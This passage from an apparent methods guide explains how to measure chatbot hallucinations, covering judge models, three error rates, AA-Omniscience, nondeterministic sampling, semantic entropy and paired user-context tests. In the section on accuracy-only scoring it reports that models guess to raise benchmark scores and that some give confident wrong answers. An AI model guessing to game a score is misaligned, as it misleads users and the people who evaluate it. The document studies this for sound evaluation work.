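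The factual prompt was also longer and included a decision tree, so the improvement could have come from its structure. Valjakka and colleagues checked this with GPT-5-mini by writing a short factual prompt and a structured faithfulness prompt. They found that nearly all the improvement came from changing the criterion from faithfulness to factual correctness. Kappa with the human labels was 0.714 for the short factual prompt and 0.739 for the structured one, but only 0.409 and 0.305 for the two faithfulness prompts.

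The best judges came close to human reliability. Claude Opus 4.7 disagreed with the first annotator on 12.4% of the 900 answers, and the second annotator disagreed with the first on 9.7% of the 300 they both graded. But the three best judges did worse on longer answers. They disagreed with the annotator on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, and on 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. Chatbots often write much more than 96 tokens, so a judge that does well on short trivia answers may do worse on real output.

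A few simple test cases aren't enough to validate a judge. All seven models passed a check with six easy examples, including a correct answer that added a true detail. Llama-3-8B passed but then missed 260 of the 401 hallucinations. Testers need to compare the judge's grades with human labels that apply their intended criterion to a sample of their own answers.

Simpler methods did worse than the good judges. ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap that many studies of hallucination detectors use for grading, missed 195 of the 401 hallucinations, even with a threshold fitted to the human labels. A program that tests whether one text follows logically from another wrongly flagged 468 of the 499 good answers at its standard setting. Published results that rely on either method measure resemblance to the reference answer more than truth.

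### Three error rates

After marking every answer, the tester has to decide what to divide the number of wrong answers by. Suppose two models are each asked 100 questions. Model B gets 40 right and 10 wrong and abstains on 50. Model C gets 90 right and 8 wrong and abstains on 2.

| Rate | Calculation | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong per question | wrong ÷ all questions | 10% | 8% |
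| Wrong per attempt | wrong ÷ (right + wrong) | 20% | 8.2% |
| Wrong per question not answered correctly | wrong ÷ (wrong + abstained) | 16.7% | 80% |

Model C makes fewer false statements in total, and a reader of one of its answers is less likely to be misled. Yet its rate per question not answered correctly is almost five times B's, because it guessed on eight of the ten questions it couldn't answer. All three figures are valid, but they measure different things. The rate per attempt is the chance that an answer the model gives is false. The rate per question not answered correctly measures how a model behaves when it doesn't know the answer, and it can be unstable for a strong model. With only ten such questions, abstaining on one more would have lowered C's rate from 80% to 70%.

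A headline such as "the model hallucinates 80% of the time" could refer to any of these three rates, and most readers will take it to mean the rate per question. A test report should give the counts of right, wrong and abstained answers so that anyone can calculate all three.

### AA-Omniscience

The best-known "hallucination rate" of this kind is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions not answered correctly. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with a test built at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The original test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out easy and ambiguous ones. The models get no search tools, and the prompt tells them that admitting they don't know is better than giving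 a wrong answer.

Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, grades the replies, and it has a fourth mark for partly correct answers. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the key is 24.8. "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain without checking a table counts as not attempted. With $c$ correct, $p$ partly correct, $i$ incorrect and $a$ unattempted answers, the two main measures are

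$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{p+i+a}\qquad \text{net score}=100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

The grading instructions also cover hedged guesses. If a model's answer is that it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment but that two named philosophers might have, the grader marks the question as not attempted, even though one of the names is right. The instructions aren't fully consistent, since they count "100.2 million" as correct when the key is "100 million", but "28.1 million" as only partly correct when the key is 28. This probably affects few answers, but it shows why testers should try a grading prompt on borderline cases before using it.

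In November 2025, Jackson and colleagues found that only three of 36 models gave more right answers than wrong ones. GPT-5 at high effort tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of only 16% but guessed far less often, with a hallucination rate of 26%.

The scores are now much higher. Version 1.1, released in October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy. It has 3,000 questions, and each model answers each one once, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. On the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort has the best net score, 67, and the best accuracy, 79%. Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort have the lowest hallucination rates, both 4%. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate at maximum effort was 59% in November 2026.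 Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% in September for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for the model before it, but that was on the older set of questions.

Claude Fable 5.2, which has the best net score, is a real example of model C. Its accuracy was 79% and its net score was 67, so it answered about 12% of the questions wrong. It didn't answer 21% of the questions correctly, so its hallucination rate, the share of those questions that it answered wrong instead of declining, must be about 57%.

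LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest hallucination rate on the leaderboard, at 8%. Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy rises with size among open-weight models, so this one probably can answer few of the questions correctly and declines most of them. Someone choosing a chatbot for factual questions should look at accuracy and the hallucination rate together.

### Why accuracy alone rewards guessing

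Most tests of language models report only accuracy, which scores both wrong answers and abstentions as zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a *Nature* paper that develops their argument from the previous year, that this scoring rewards guessing. A model with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average by guessing and none by abstaining. Guessing therefore raises the expected score even when the chance of being right is 1%, as it does for a student in an exam with no penalty for wrong answers.

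Two OpenAI models were tested on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, under two conditions. In one, the prompt contained only the question, while in the other it also included an instruction to guess if unsure, because only correct answers would earn credit.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Question only: right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Question only: wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Question only: no answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
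| Told to guess: right | 21.8% | 20.2% |
| Told to guess: wrong | 76.7% | 79.3% |
| Told to guess: no answer | 1.5% | 0.4% |

When the models see only the question, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gives almost four times as many wrong answers. When both models guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate. So o4-mini's higher accuracy came from guessing more often, not from greater knowledge.

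Kalai and colleagues also examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for "I don't know". On its ten-point scale, an unhelpful reply may get 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6.

Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-L$, then answering pays only when

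$$p-(1-p)L>0,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad p>\frac{L}{1+L}$$

If the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, answering is worthwhile above 50% confidence. The threshold rises to 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. The AA-Omniscience net score uses a penalty of 1, but its prompt only encourages abstention without stating the penalty, so the model isn't given an exact confidence threshold for answering.

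Kalai and colleagues tested the idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They used a simple method for reducing hallucinations, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. The method looked harmful for every model when scored on ordinary accuracy, and GPT-5's accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.42. It looked helpful when scored with a stated penalty of 1, and GPT-5's score rose from 0.18 to 0.30.

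Most of this reversal comes from the penalty itself, not from stating it. When wrong answers lost a point but the question didn't include this rule, the method still raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. Stating the penalty mainly helped the models without the method, which became more cautious on their own. Kalai and colleagues also report that the method improves plain accuracy when the question includes an instruction to guess, but in that condition they used a different procedure, which picks the better of the two answers and never abstains.

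The experiment shows that the scoring rule can decide whether a safeguard looks worthwhile. It doesn't show how much of today's hallucination the scoring rules have caused, because Kalai and colleagues didn't train models under different rules and compare them. Developers who compete on the same leaderboards have hallucination rates as far apart as 4% and 59% on AA-Omniscience, so a good deal must depend on their own choices. Three of the four researchers work or have worked at OpenAI, and a company that builds models benefits from an argument that puts much of the responsibility on benchmarks, though this doesn't affect the arithmetic.

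Kalai and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Real users rarely state how sure they want a chatbot to be, so questions without a stated penalty are closer to everyday use. The right penalty also varies, because a made-up acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for a lift. Finally, a grading scheme with only three marks has no good way to score an answer that begins "I would guess".

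Jackson and colleagues raise a different problem with penalties. In their 2025 results, a model that refused every question would have scored 0 and come fourth out of 36. No real model did this, but Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could subtract only half a point for a wrong answer. By the formula above, that would make guessing worthwhile at any confidence over one-third, which would bring back some of the guessing the penalty was meant to prevent.

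### What these benchmarks leave out

SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience give the model each question without any user context. Their questions are also written so that the answer doesn't depend on the asker's circumstances. In an example from Jackson and colleagues, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" became a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. Lawyers in Texas and Mumbai might need different answers to the original question, but the revised one has the same answer for both.

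The AA-Omniscience score can't reflect how a model uses information about the user. The benchmark also gives "I need more context" the same mark as "I don't know", so a model that sensibly asks which country the user is in gets no more credit than one that says it doesn't know.

A chatbot with a hallucination rate of 4% on such a test could still tell someone in Sydney to call 911 because its memory lists their location as Boston. To catch that error, a tester has to supply the memory along with the question and grade the reply against an answer key for the user's actual location.

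## Repeating the same request: chance variation and what it reveals about error

If a chatbot tells someone in Sydney to call 911, a tester should send the identical request several more times before blaming the user's stored location, because the wrong number may appear by chance in only one of ten tries. Repeating the request shows how much the answers vary by chance. It also gives some evidence about whether an answer is true, since a model's false answers tend to vary more than its true ones, although some false answers appear every time.

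### Why identical requests give different answers

A model gives each possible next token a score $z_i$. The software turns the scores into probabilities using a setting called the temperature, $T$:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Lowering the temperature makes the most probable token more likely to be chosen. If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% at temperature 1, they have 69% and 31% at 0.5, and about 98% and 2% at 0.1. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so identical requests should give identical answers.

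Repeating a prompt at temperature 0 often doesn't produce the same text. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines gave the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. They got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of the city.

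The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, $(0.1+10^{20})-10^{20}$ comes out as 0, while $0.1+(10^{20}-10^{20})$ comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. A change in server load can therefore change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, and the rest of the answer can then change too.

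Thinking Machines wrote routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts then came out identical. The routines were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. Someone testing a commercial chatbot can't install such routines, and usually can't see or set the temperature in the app either, so they have to expect some variation and measure it.

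The Feynman test also affects how to run the comparison. A tester should compare the meanings of the answers, because counting different texts would greatly exaggerate how much the content varied. And because server load can affect the answers, alternating between the two versions of a request is safer than sending all the Boston ones at noon and all the Sydney ones at midnight.

### Setting the noise baseline

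To find the noise baseline, send the identical request $n$ times and compare every pair of answers. Let $d(y_i,y_j)$ be 1 if two answers differ in the respect that matters for the test, and 0 if they don't. The baseline is the share of pairs that differ:

$$B=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}d(y_i,y_j)$$

Suppose ten requests for the emergency number in Sydney return "000" seven times and "112" three times. Of the 45 pairs of answers, $7\times3=21$ differ, so the baseline is 47%. Yet none of the answers is wrong for someone calling from a mobile phone. The baseline measures how often answers vary, and calculating an error rate requires checking them against the answer key.

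Testers often use too few repeats to catch an occasional error. A model that gets a question wrong 20% of the time still gives five right answers in a row with probability $0.8^5$, or about 33%. If the error rate is $e$, the chance of $n$ right answers in a row is $(1-e)^n$, so a 95% chance of seeing at least one error takes

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-e)}$$

repeats.

| Error rate on this question | Chance that five repeats are all right | Repeats for a 95% chance of seeing an error |
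|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 5 |
| 20% | 33% | 14 |
| 10% | 59% | 29 |
| 5% | 77% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |

If ten repeats of a request all give correct answers, the true error rate could still be as high as 26% (the 95% upper limit, $1-0.05^{1/10}$). With only five repeats, all correct, it could be as high as 45%.

The best way to divide a limited number of requests depends on the purpose. For an average baseline over a question set, asking 500 questions twice will usually give a more precise figure than asking 50 questions twenty times, because questions differ so much. For a single alarming answer, the tester needs to use the repeats on that one question.

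These calculations assume that the repeats are independent. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) justifies the assumption on the grounds that every call has its own random draws and starts from an empty context. Repeats typed into one conversation aren't independent, because the model sees its earlier answers and may copy them. Each repeat needs a new conversation with memory turned off or, if memory is being tested, with the same stored memory every time.

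### Finding errors through disagreement

Repeating a request can reveal likely errors even without an answer key, because a model's answers should mostly agree when it has learned a fact well and differ when it is guessing. Manakul and colleagues used this idea in 2023 to build a detector called SelfCheckGPT. *BEACON* (2026) describes the method as sampling several responses and scoring how well each pair agrees, using shared words, similarity of meaning, or the probability that one response contradicts the other.

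The best-known successor is semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) describe in three steps in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*.

1. Sample several answers to the question. They used ten, at temperature 1, plus one at a temperature of 0.1 to stand for the model's best answer, which they graded.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, which means that if either is true, so is the other. The check has to take the question into account, because the single word "Paris" entails "The capital of France is Paris" only as a reply to a question about France's capital. The program compares each new answer with one member of every existing group, and starts a new group if none matches. GPT-3.5 judged the entailment.
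3. Compute the entropy of the groups, where $p(c)$ is the probability of meaning $c$:

$$SE=-\sum_c p(c)\log p(c)$$

The standard version computes $p(c)$ from the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens. A simpler "discrete" version uses the share of answers in each group, so it needs only the text. It worked about as well in the original tests.

In an invented example, someone asks a chatbot for the capital of Australia ten times. It answers Canberra six times (in wordings such as "Canberra" and "It's Canberra"), Sydney three times and Melbourne once.

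| Meaning | Answers | $p(c)$ | $-p(c)\ln p(c)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| Sydney | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Melbourne | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Semantic entropy | | | 0.90 |

Ten answers with the same meaning would score 0, and ten with different meanings would score $\ln 10$, or 2.30. Some researchers use base 2 instead of the natural logarithm, which would turn a score of 0.90 into 1.30, so readers need to know the base to use a published threshold.

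Farquhar and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher entropy score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 over 30 combinations of six models and five question sets. Three other methods scored between 0.687 and 0.698: calculating entropy over exact wordings, asking the model whether its answer was true, and training a classifier on the model's internal state. The models came from the now obsolete Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families.

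Longer answers need an extra step, because two good biographies of one person may cover different events. The researchers had a program split GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people into 150 claims and write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered every question three times, and the researchers scored each claim by the entropy of those answers and the original claim together. This method also detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was true.

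Grouping answers by meaning can go wrong. When Llama 2 gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as 1998 and sometimes as 1 October 1998, the program put the answers into two groups, because the full date entails the year but not the reverse, and wrongly flagged the fact as doubtful. A tester who cares only about the year has to say so in the grouping instructions.

The method is meant to detect only answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, which Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations. In their example, a model names the target of the cancer drug sotorasib correctly on one try and incorrectly on the next. Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" for nearly the opposite, an error that recurs however the question is phrased. They call an error that disappears with rewording a "semantic illusion".

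### How the method fares on newer models

Results since 2024 have been uneven. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs for four small models on TriviaQA: 0.884 for Llama 3.2 3B, 0.844 for Qwen3 4B, 0.823 for Ministral 8B and 0.752 for Gemma 3 4B. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026), scores ranged from 0.657 to 0.778 for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters across three question sets. On the mixed benchmark in *BEACON*, semantic entropy scored 0.595 and a version of SelfCheckGPT scored 0.579, compared with 0.825 for a detector that combines 31 signals, including semantic entropy. The benchmark comes from the team that built the 31-signal detector, so the size of the gap may differ on other tests.

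In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets with the same prompts and grading, and found that a detector's success depended on the model and the task. Detectors that need repeated answers may not be worth the extra runs. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) scored answers from the token probabilities of a single run, and across ten models they found no statistically significant difference in performance from methods that sample several answers. Testers can only use this method if the provider reveals those probabilities. The newest models in the study were the GPT-4.1 family from 2025, so the result may not hold for current chatbots.

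Phillips and colleagues found that many of Qwen3 4B's answers had an entropy of zero and that these included both true and false ones, so no entropy threshold could separate the true from the false. This matters most when someone wants very few errors. Refusing to answer whenever entropy was high couldn't bring Ministral 8B's error rate on biomedical questions below 15% unless the model refused nearly everything. Adding a classifier trained to predict correctness from the model's internal state helped, but it needs graded examples and access to the model.

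Most leading chatbots now work through a chain of reasoning before they answer, which may make their mistakes more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, could test this cleanly because Qwen3 lets users turn reasoning on or off without changing the model. Two sizes of the model answered each of 1,171 problems eight times in each mode. If a problem has $n$ wrong answers, of which $n_a$ give the particular wrong answer $a$, then the chance that two of them match is

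$$C=\sum_a\frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

With five wrong answers, three of one kind and two of another, $C$ is $(6+2)/20=0.4$.

Turning reasoning on raised the average $C$ in all ten comparisons of model size and problem set. On MATH-500, a set of maths problems, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49 for the 32-billion-parameter model. Reasoning also prevented many errors, so the rise isn't only the same mistakes becoming more uniform. But it remained when Althoubi compared only the problems that both modes got wrong at least twice. All the questions were maths or multiple choice, so it is still unknown whether reasoning has the same effect on open factual questions. Even so, a tester of a reasoning model has good reason to be wary of agreement between repeated answers.

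### Errors that come back every time

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) named repeated mistakes "self-consistent errors" in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took the model's answer at temperature 0, then sampled 15 more at temperature 0.5. A wrong first answer is a self-consistent error if all 15 samples have the same meaning as it, and an inconsistent error if any of them differs.

They counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors on science and trivia questions in nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters. Inconsistent errors fell sharply as the models got larger, while self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. A larger model therefore makes fewer mistakes, but repeating a question exposes a smaller share of them. The models date from 2024, and newer models differ in more than size.

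Tan and colleagues then tried four kinds of detector on each kind of error. The table gives the AUROC averaged over four models and two question sets.

| Detector | What it uses | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | How probable the model found its own answer | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Self-assessment | The probability the model gives to "True" when asked about its answer | 0.79 | 0.66 |
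| Semantic entropy | The spread of repeated answers | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Trained probe | The model's internal state, with graded answers to learn from | 0.91 | 0.81 |

On self-consistent errors, semantic entropy falls from second-best detector to worse than chance. This is almost inevitable, because these errors are defined by having no spread across repeats, while some of the right answers they are compared with do vary. The decline in the other detectors is more informative, since none of them uses repeats. Self-consistent errors are harder to tell apart from right answers even in the model's internal state.

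These errors are much more common in some models than in others. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested three models on FinQA, a set of questions about companies' financial reports. Wrong answers that stayed the same over eight repeats made up 19% of all answers for Qwen3-8B, 14% for Gemma-2-9B and 5% for Llama-3.1-8B. On an easier set of financial questions, the share was 4% to 7%. In July 2026, Li and colleagues measured repeated errors as a share of hallucinations rather than of all answers. About 12% of Llama-3-8B's hallucinations on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, came out as identical text ten times in a row. This is a lower limit for errors that keep the same meaning, because a model can also repeat a mistake in different words.

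Comparing such figures is risky because they depend on how many repeats the researchers used. Suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer 90% of the time. That answer will appear in every response in 43% of tests with eight repeats, but in only 21% of tests with 15. Lowering the temperature also makes more errors look self-consistent. Anyone who reports self-consistent errors should therefore state the number of repeats and the temperature.

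In long answers, one false claim can also lead to another. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked claims in such answers from four Qwen3 models. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first in the run. The follow-on claims were also nearly four times as common. Once a biography contains the wrong university, the model may name that university's city with little variation across repeats. Asking about the city in a new conversation should help, because the input no longer contains the false premise.

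### Checking with a second model or an outside source

More repeats won't expose an error that the model always makes, so the tester has to change something, and the wording is easy to change. In *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*, Joo, Min and colleagues (2025) made an old OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, begin its answer with a phrase such as "It must be" or "I am not sure but it could be". Between 83% and 90% of the true answers stayed the same, compared with 33% to 48% of the false ones. True answers were thus roughly twice as likely as false ones to stay the same, so an unchanged answer is useful evidence of truth but far from proof.

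A second model can help because it may not share the first one's mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. They fed each answer into a second model and trained a probe on that model's internal state. Combining this probe with the first model's probe raised the average AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.81 to 0.86. When they trained the probes on one question set and tested them on the other, which is closer to real use, the AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.83.

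For Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the science questions, a probe on a second model, Llama3.1-70B, scored 0.874, nearly as high as the 0.879 from combining it with a probe on Qwen2.5-7B itself. The Qwen2.5-7B probe alone scored 0.825. This helps anyone testing a closed chatbot, because the second model can be an open-weight one that they run themselves. They would still need graded answers to train the probe.

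Putting the question to both models and comparing their answers is simpler. This will flag a right answer whenever only the second model is wrong, and agreement doesn't prove that an answer is right. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, compared GPT-4.1 models with Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 on GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions. The two smaller Claude models chose the same wrong option as the GPT models more often than chance would explain. That doesn't contradict the 9.6%, since an overlap can be small and still exceed chance, and four options leave less room for different mistakes. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they may well all pick up a popular misconception.

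People who can retrain the model can also train it on several differently worded versions of each right answer. Li and colleagues did this, hoping that false answers would then vary in meaning as well. The AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.705 to as much as 0.759 for Llama-3-8B on SQuAD, and from 0.732 to 0.839 for Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA. Ordinary training on the same task raised the Qwen figure to 0.803, so varied wording accounts for only part of that gain.

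Outside evidence is the best check because the model's mistakes don't affect it. How much it helps is harder to measure. Farquhar and colleagues withheld the source passages from their models because the models made too few errors to study when given the passages. But those passages contained the answers, and a search may not find a page that does. Since the pages a chatbot cites can be wrong, the tester should check important claims against a source the chatbot didn't choose, such as the Australian government's page on emergency numbers.

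### What agreement and disagreement each allow a tester to infer

When a question has one right answer for a given user, a tester can use incompatible answers to work out the minimum number of errors without knowing which answer is right. In the Australian example, the largest group of matching answers contains six of the ten, so at least four must be wrong.

Agreement among repeated answers supports a weaker inference, and the strength of that inference varies by model. *Confidently Wrong* gives figures that can be used to calculate how often an answer was wrong when eight repeats agreed and when they did not.

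| Share of FinQA answers that were wrong | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 30% | 40% |
| All eight repeats agreed | about 23% | about 14% |
| At least one repeat differed | about 60% | about 55% |

When Llama's repeated answers agreed, the risk of error was about a third of its usual level. Agreement made much less difference for Qwen, because 82% of its answers were unanimous. For both models, disagreement was a good reason to look more closely.

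On hard questions, agreement among repeated answers can be almost useless as a sign of accuracy. In Ding's data, GPT-4.1's most common answer over 50 repeats was wrong on 52% of the GPQA Diamond entries, and on 48% of those where at least 80% of the repeats agreed. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini's answers agreed less often, but its error rate fell more, from 48% overall to 36% on the high-agreement entries. The data came from 53 graduate students who wrote their own prompts and didn't record the exact model version. In a smaller rerun with a recorded version, GPT-4.1 was again more consistent than GPT-4.1-mini but no more accurate.

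A tester should check unanimous answers against the answer key as carefully as scattered ones. Unanimity does show that chance variation is small. If the chatbot answers "911" in all 20 repeats with one stored profile and "000" in all 20 with another, a random slip is very unlikely to explain the difference, even though the repeats can't show which number is right.

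## Varying the user's context and subtracting chance

Most results are less clear-cut than 20 matching answers in each context. If a chatbot answers "000" 16 times out of 20 for a user in Sydney and 11 times out of 20 for a user with no stated location, the tester has to work out how much of the gap comes from the location and how much from chance.

### The paired test

The paired context test compares a chatbot's answers to one question in two user contexts that differ in a single feature.

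1. Fix the question's wording, and write the right answer for each context into the key.
2. Choose one feature, such as the user's country, and two values for it. Keep the rest of the context the same, including its length.
3. Send the request about 20 times in each context, alternating between the contexts and starting a new conversation each time.
4. Group the answers by meaning, and compare the spread between contexts with the noise baseline within each one.

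Two more batches of requests make the result easier to interpret. The first has no country in the context and shows the model's default answer. Without this batch, a tester can't tell whether the context caused a false answer or the model would have given it anyway. The second repeats one of the original contexts as a null comparison, because any difference between two batches from the same context is a false alarm. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a check of this kind, which compares two samples from one model.

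One answer per context is rarely enough to separate the context's effect from chance. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) scored answers by their usefulness to an average user. Differences between repeated answers accounted for 25% of the variance in the scores, about as much as the 24% that came from some models being especially good at some prompts. With a single answer per model and prompt, roughly half of these apparent special strengths would therefore be due to chance. The paper compared models, but the same problem arises when a tester looks for contexts that affect some questions more than others.

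Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove chance, because this changes what the test measures. Suppose the probability of a certain answer is 45% in one context and 55% in the other. At temperature 0 the model would never give that answer in the first context and always give it in the second, so a 10-point difference would look like a 100-point one. A change from 60% to 95% would disappear, because the model would always give that answer in both contexts.

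### Splitting the spread into chance and context

The semantic entropy of repeated answers can be divided exactly into a part due to chance and a part due to context. Let $x$ be the question, $Y$ the meaning of the answer and $U$ the user context, with $y$ and $u$ for their particular values. Let $p(u)$ be the share of requests sent in context $u$, and $p(y\mid x,u)$ the share of answers in that context with meaning $y$. Pooling all the contexts gives

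$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_u p(u)\,p(y\mid x,u)$$

The dependence of the answer on the context is the mutual information $I(Y;U\mid x)$. It compares each context's answers with the pooled ones:

$$I(Y;U\mid x)=\sum_u p(u)\sum_y p(y\mid x,u)\log_2\frac{p(y\mid x,u)}{p(y\mid x)}$$

If every context produces the same mix of answers, each fraction is 1, each logarithm is 0 and so is the total. Writing the logarithm of the fraction as a difference splits the sum in two:

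$$I(Y;U\mid x)=\sum_u p(u)\sum_y p(y\mid x,u)\log_2 p(y\mid x,u)-\sum_y p(y\mid x)\log_2 p(y\mid x)$$

Before the minus sign stands the average entropy within contexts, with its sign reversed. The rest, including the minus sign, is the entropy of the pooled answers. Rearranging gives

$$H(Y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_u[H(Y\mid x,u)]+I(Y;U\mid x)$$

Here $H(Y\mid x)$ is the total spread of the pooled answers, $H(Y\mid x,u)$ is the spread within context $u$, and $\mathbb{E}_u$ is the average over contexts, weighted by $p(u)$. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, and the context part can't exceed 1 bit for two contexts with equal numbers of requests.

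In *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, Kunievsky and Evans (2025) also measure the variation that comes from the wording of the request. In one experiment, they had five open-weight models approve or reject loans for 12 invented applicants. They worded the request in ten ways and collected 25 answers from each model for every combination of applicant and wording. This let them estimate how much of the variation came from the applicant, how much from the wording and how much from chance.

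Differences in wording can easily obscure the effect of a user's context. Kunievsky and Evans asked Gemma 3 27B how many hours a month a mid-sized city's social planning department spends coordinating events. With some wordings most estimates were around 40 hours, and with others many were above 100. Wording accounted for 69% of the variation in answers to this question. A tester who writes "I live in the UK" in one context and "User country: United States" in the other has changed the wording as well as the country. Using the same sentence pattern for both avoids this, and repeating the test with several wordings of the question shows whether the result depends on one of them.

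### The tax-year example

Suppose a tester asks "When does the tax year end?" 20 times for a user in the United Kingdom and 20 times for one in the United States. For an individual taxpayer the right answers are 5 April and, in the usual case, 31 December. These invented results include some errors:

| Context | "5 April" | "31 December" | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK user | 16 | 4 | 0.722 bits |
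| US user | 0 | 20 | 0 bits |
| Both together | 16 | 24 | 0.971 bits |

The average entropy within contexts is $(0.722+0)/2=0.361$ bits. Subtracting it from the total leaves $0.971-0.361=0.610$ bits, so the country accounts for about 63% of the spread and chance for the rest.

The error rate depends on the answer key:

| Answer key | Answers marked wrong | Reported error rate | Real errors passed |
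|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts only 31 December | 16 | 40% | 4 |
| Has an answer for each country | 4 | 10% | 0 |

With the single-answer key, the grader misgrades every UK answer, failing the 16 right ones and passing the four wrong ones. The context-aware key gives the correct overall error rate of 10%, but this combines 20% for the UK user with 0% for the US user, so a report should give both users' rates.

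The batch with no country helps explain the four errors. If the model answers "31 December" by default, it probably failed to use the UK location in those cases and gave the American date instead. Failing to use the context requires a different fix from an error that the context caused.

Now suppose the same counts came from a question about a fixed fact, such as the year the *Titanic* sank. The UK user gets "1913" 16 times and "1912" four times, while the US user gets "1912" every time. The entropies are still 0.971 bits in total, 0.361 within contexts and 0.610 from the context. But the correct answer is 1912 for every user, so 16 of the 40 answers are wrong. If the model also answers "1912" when it receives no country, these are context-induced errors.

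The entropy split can therefore detect that answers depend on the context, but only the answer key can establish whether they should.

### Small samples, long answers and refusals

The entropy split can show a context effect where none exists. Suppose a tester asks for film recommendations 20 times in each of two contexts, and all 40 lists are different. The total entropy is $\log_2 40=5.32$ bits and the entropy within each context is $\log_2 20=4.32$ bits. The difference is 1 bit, the largest possible context effect, even if the model ignored the context.

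This is an extreme case of a general bias. With few answers per context, the answers differ between contexts by chance, and a simple calculation counts those differences as dependence on the context. Kunievsky and Evans describe the same problem for numerical answers. They suggest 20 to 30 answers for most combinations of context and wording, and fewer than five answers for very few combinations, unless the tester uses a statistical model that allows for the noise. With such a model, they found that the share of variation that came from what the user wanted hardly changed when they cut the answers per combination from 25 to five (0.385 and 0.387).

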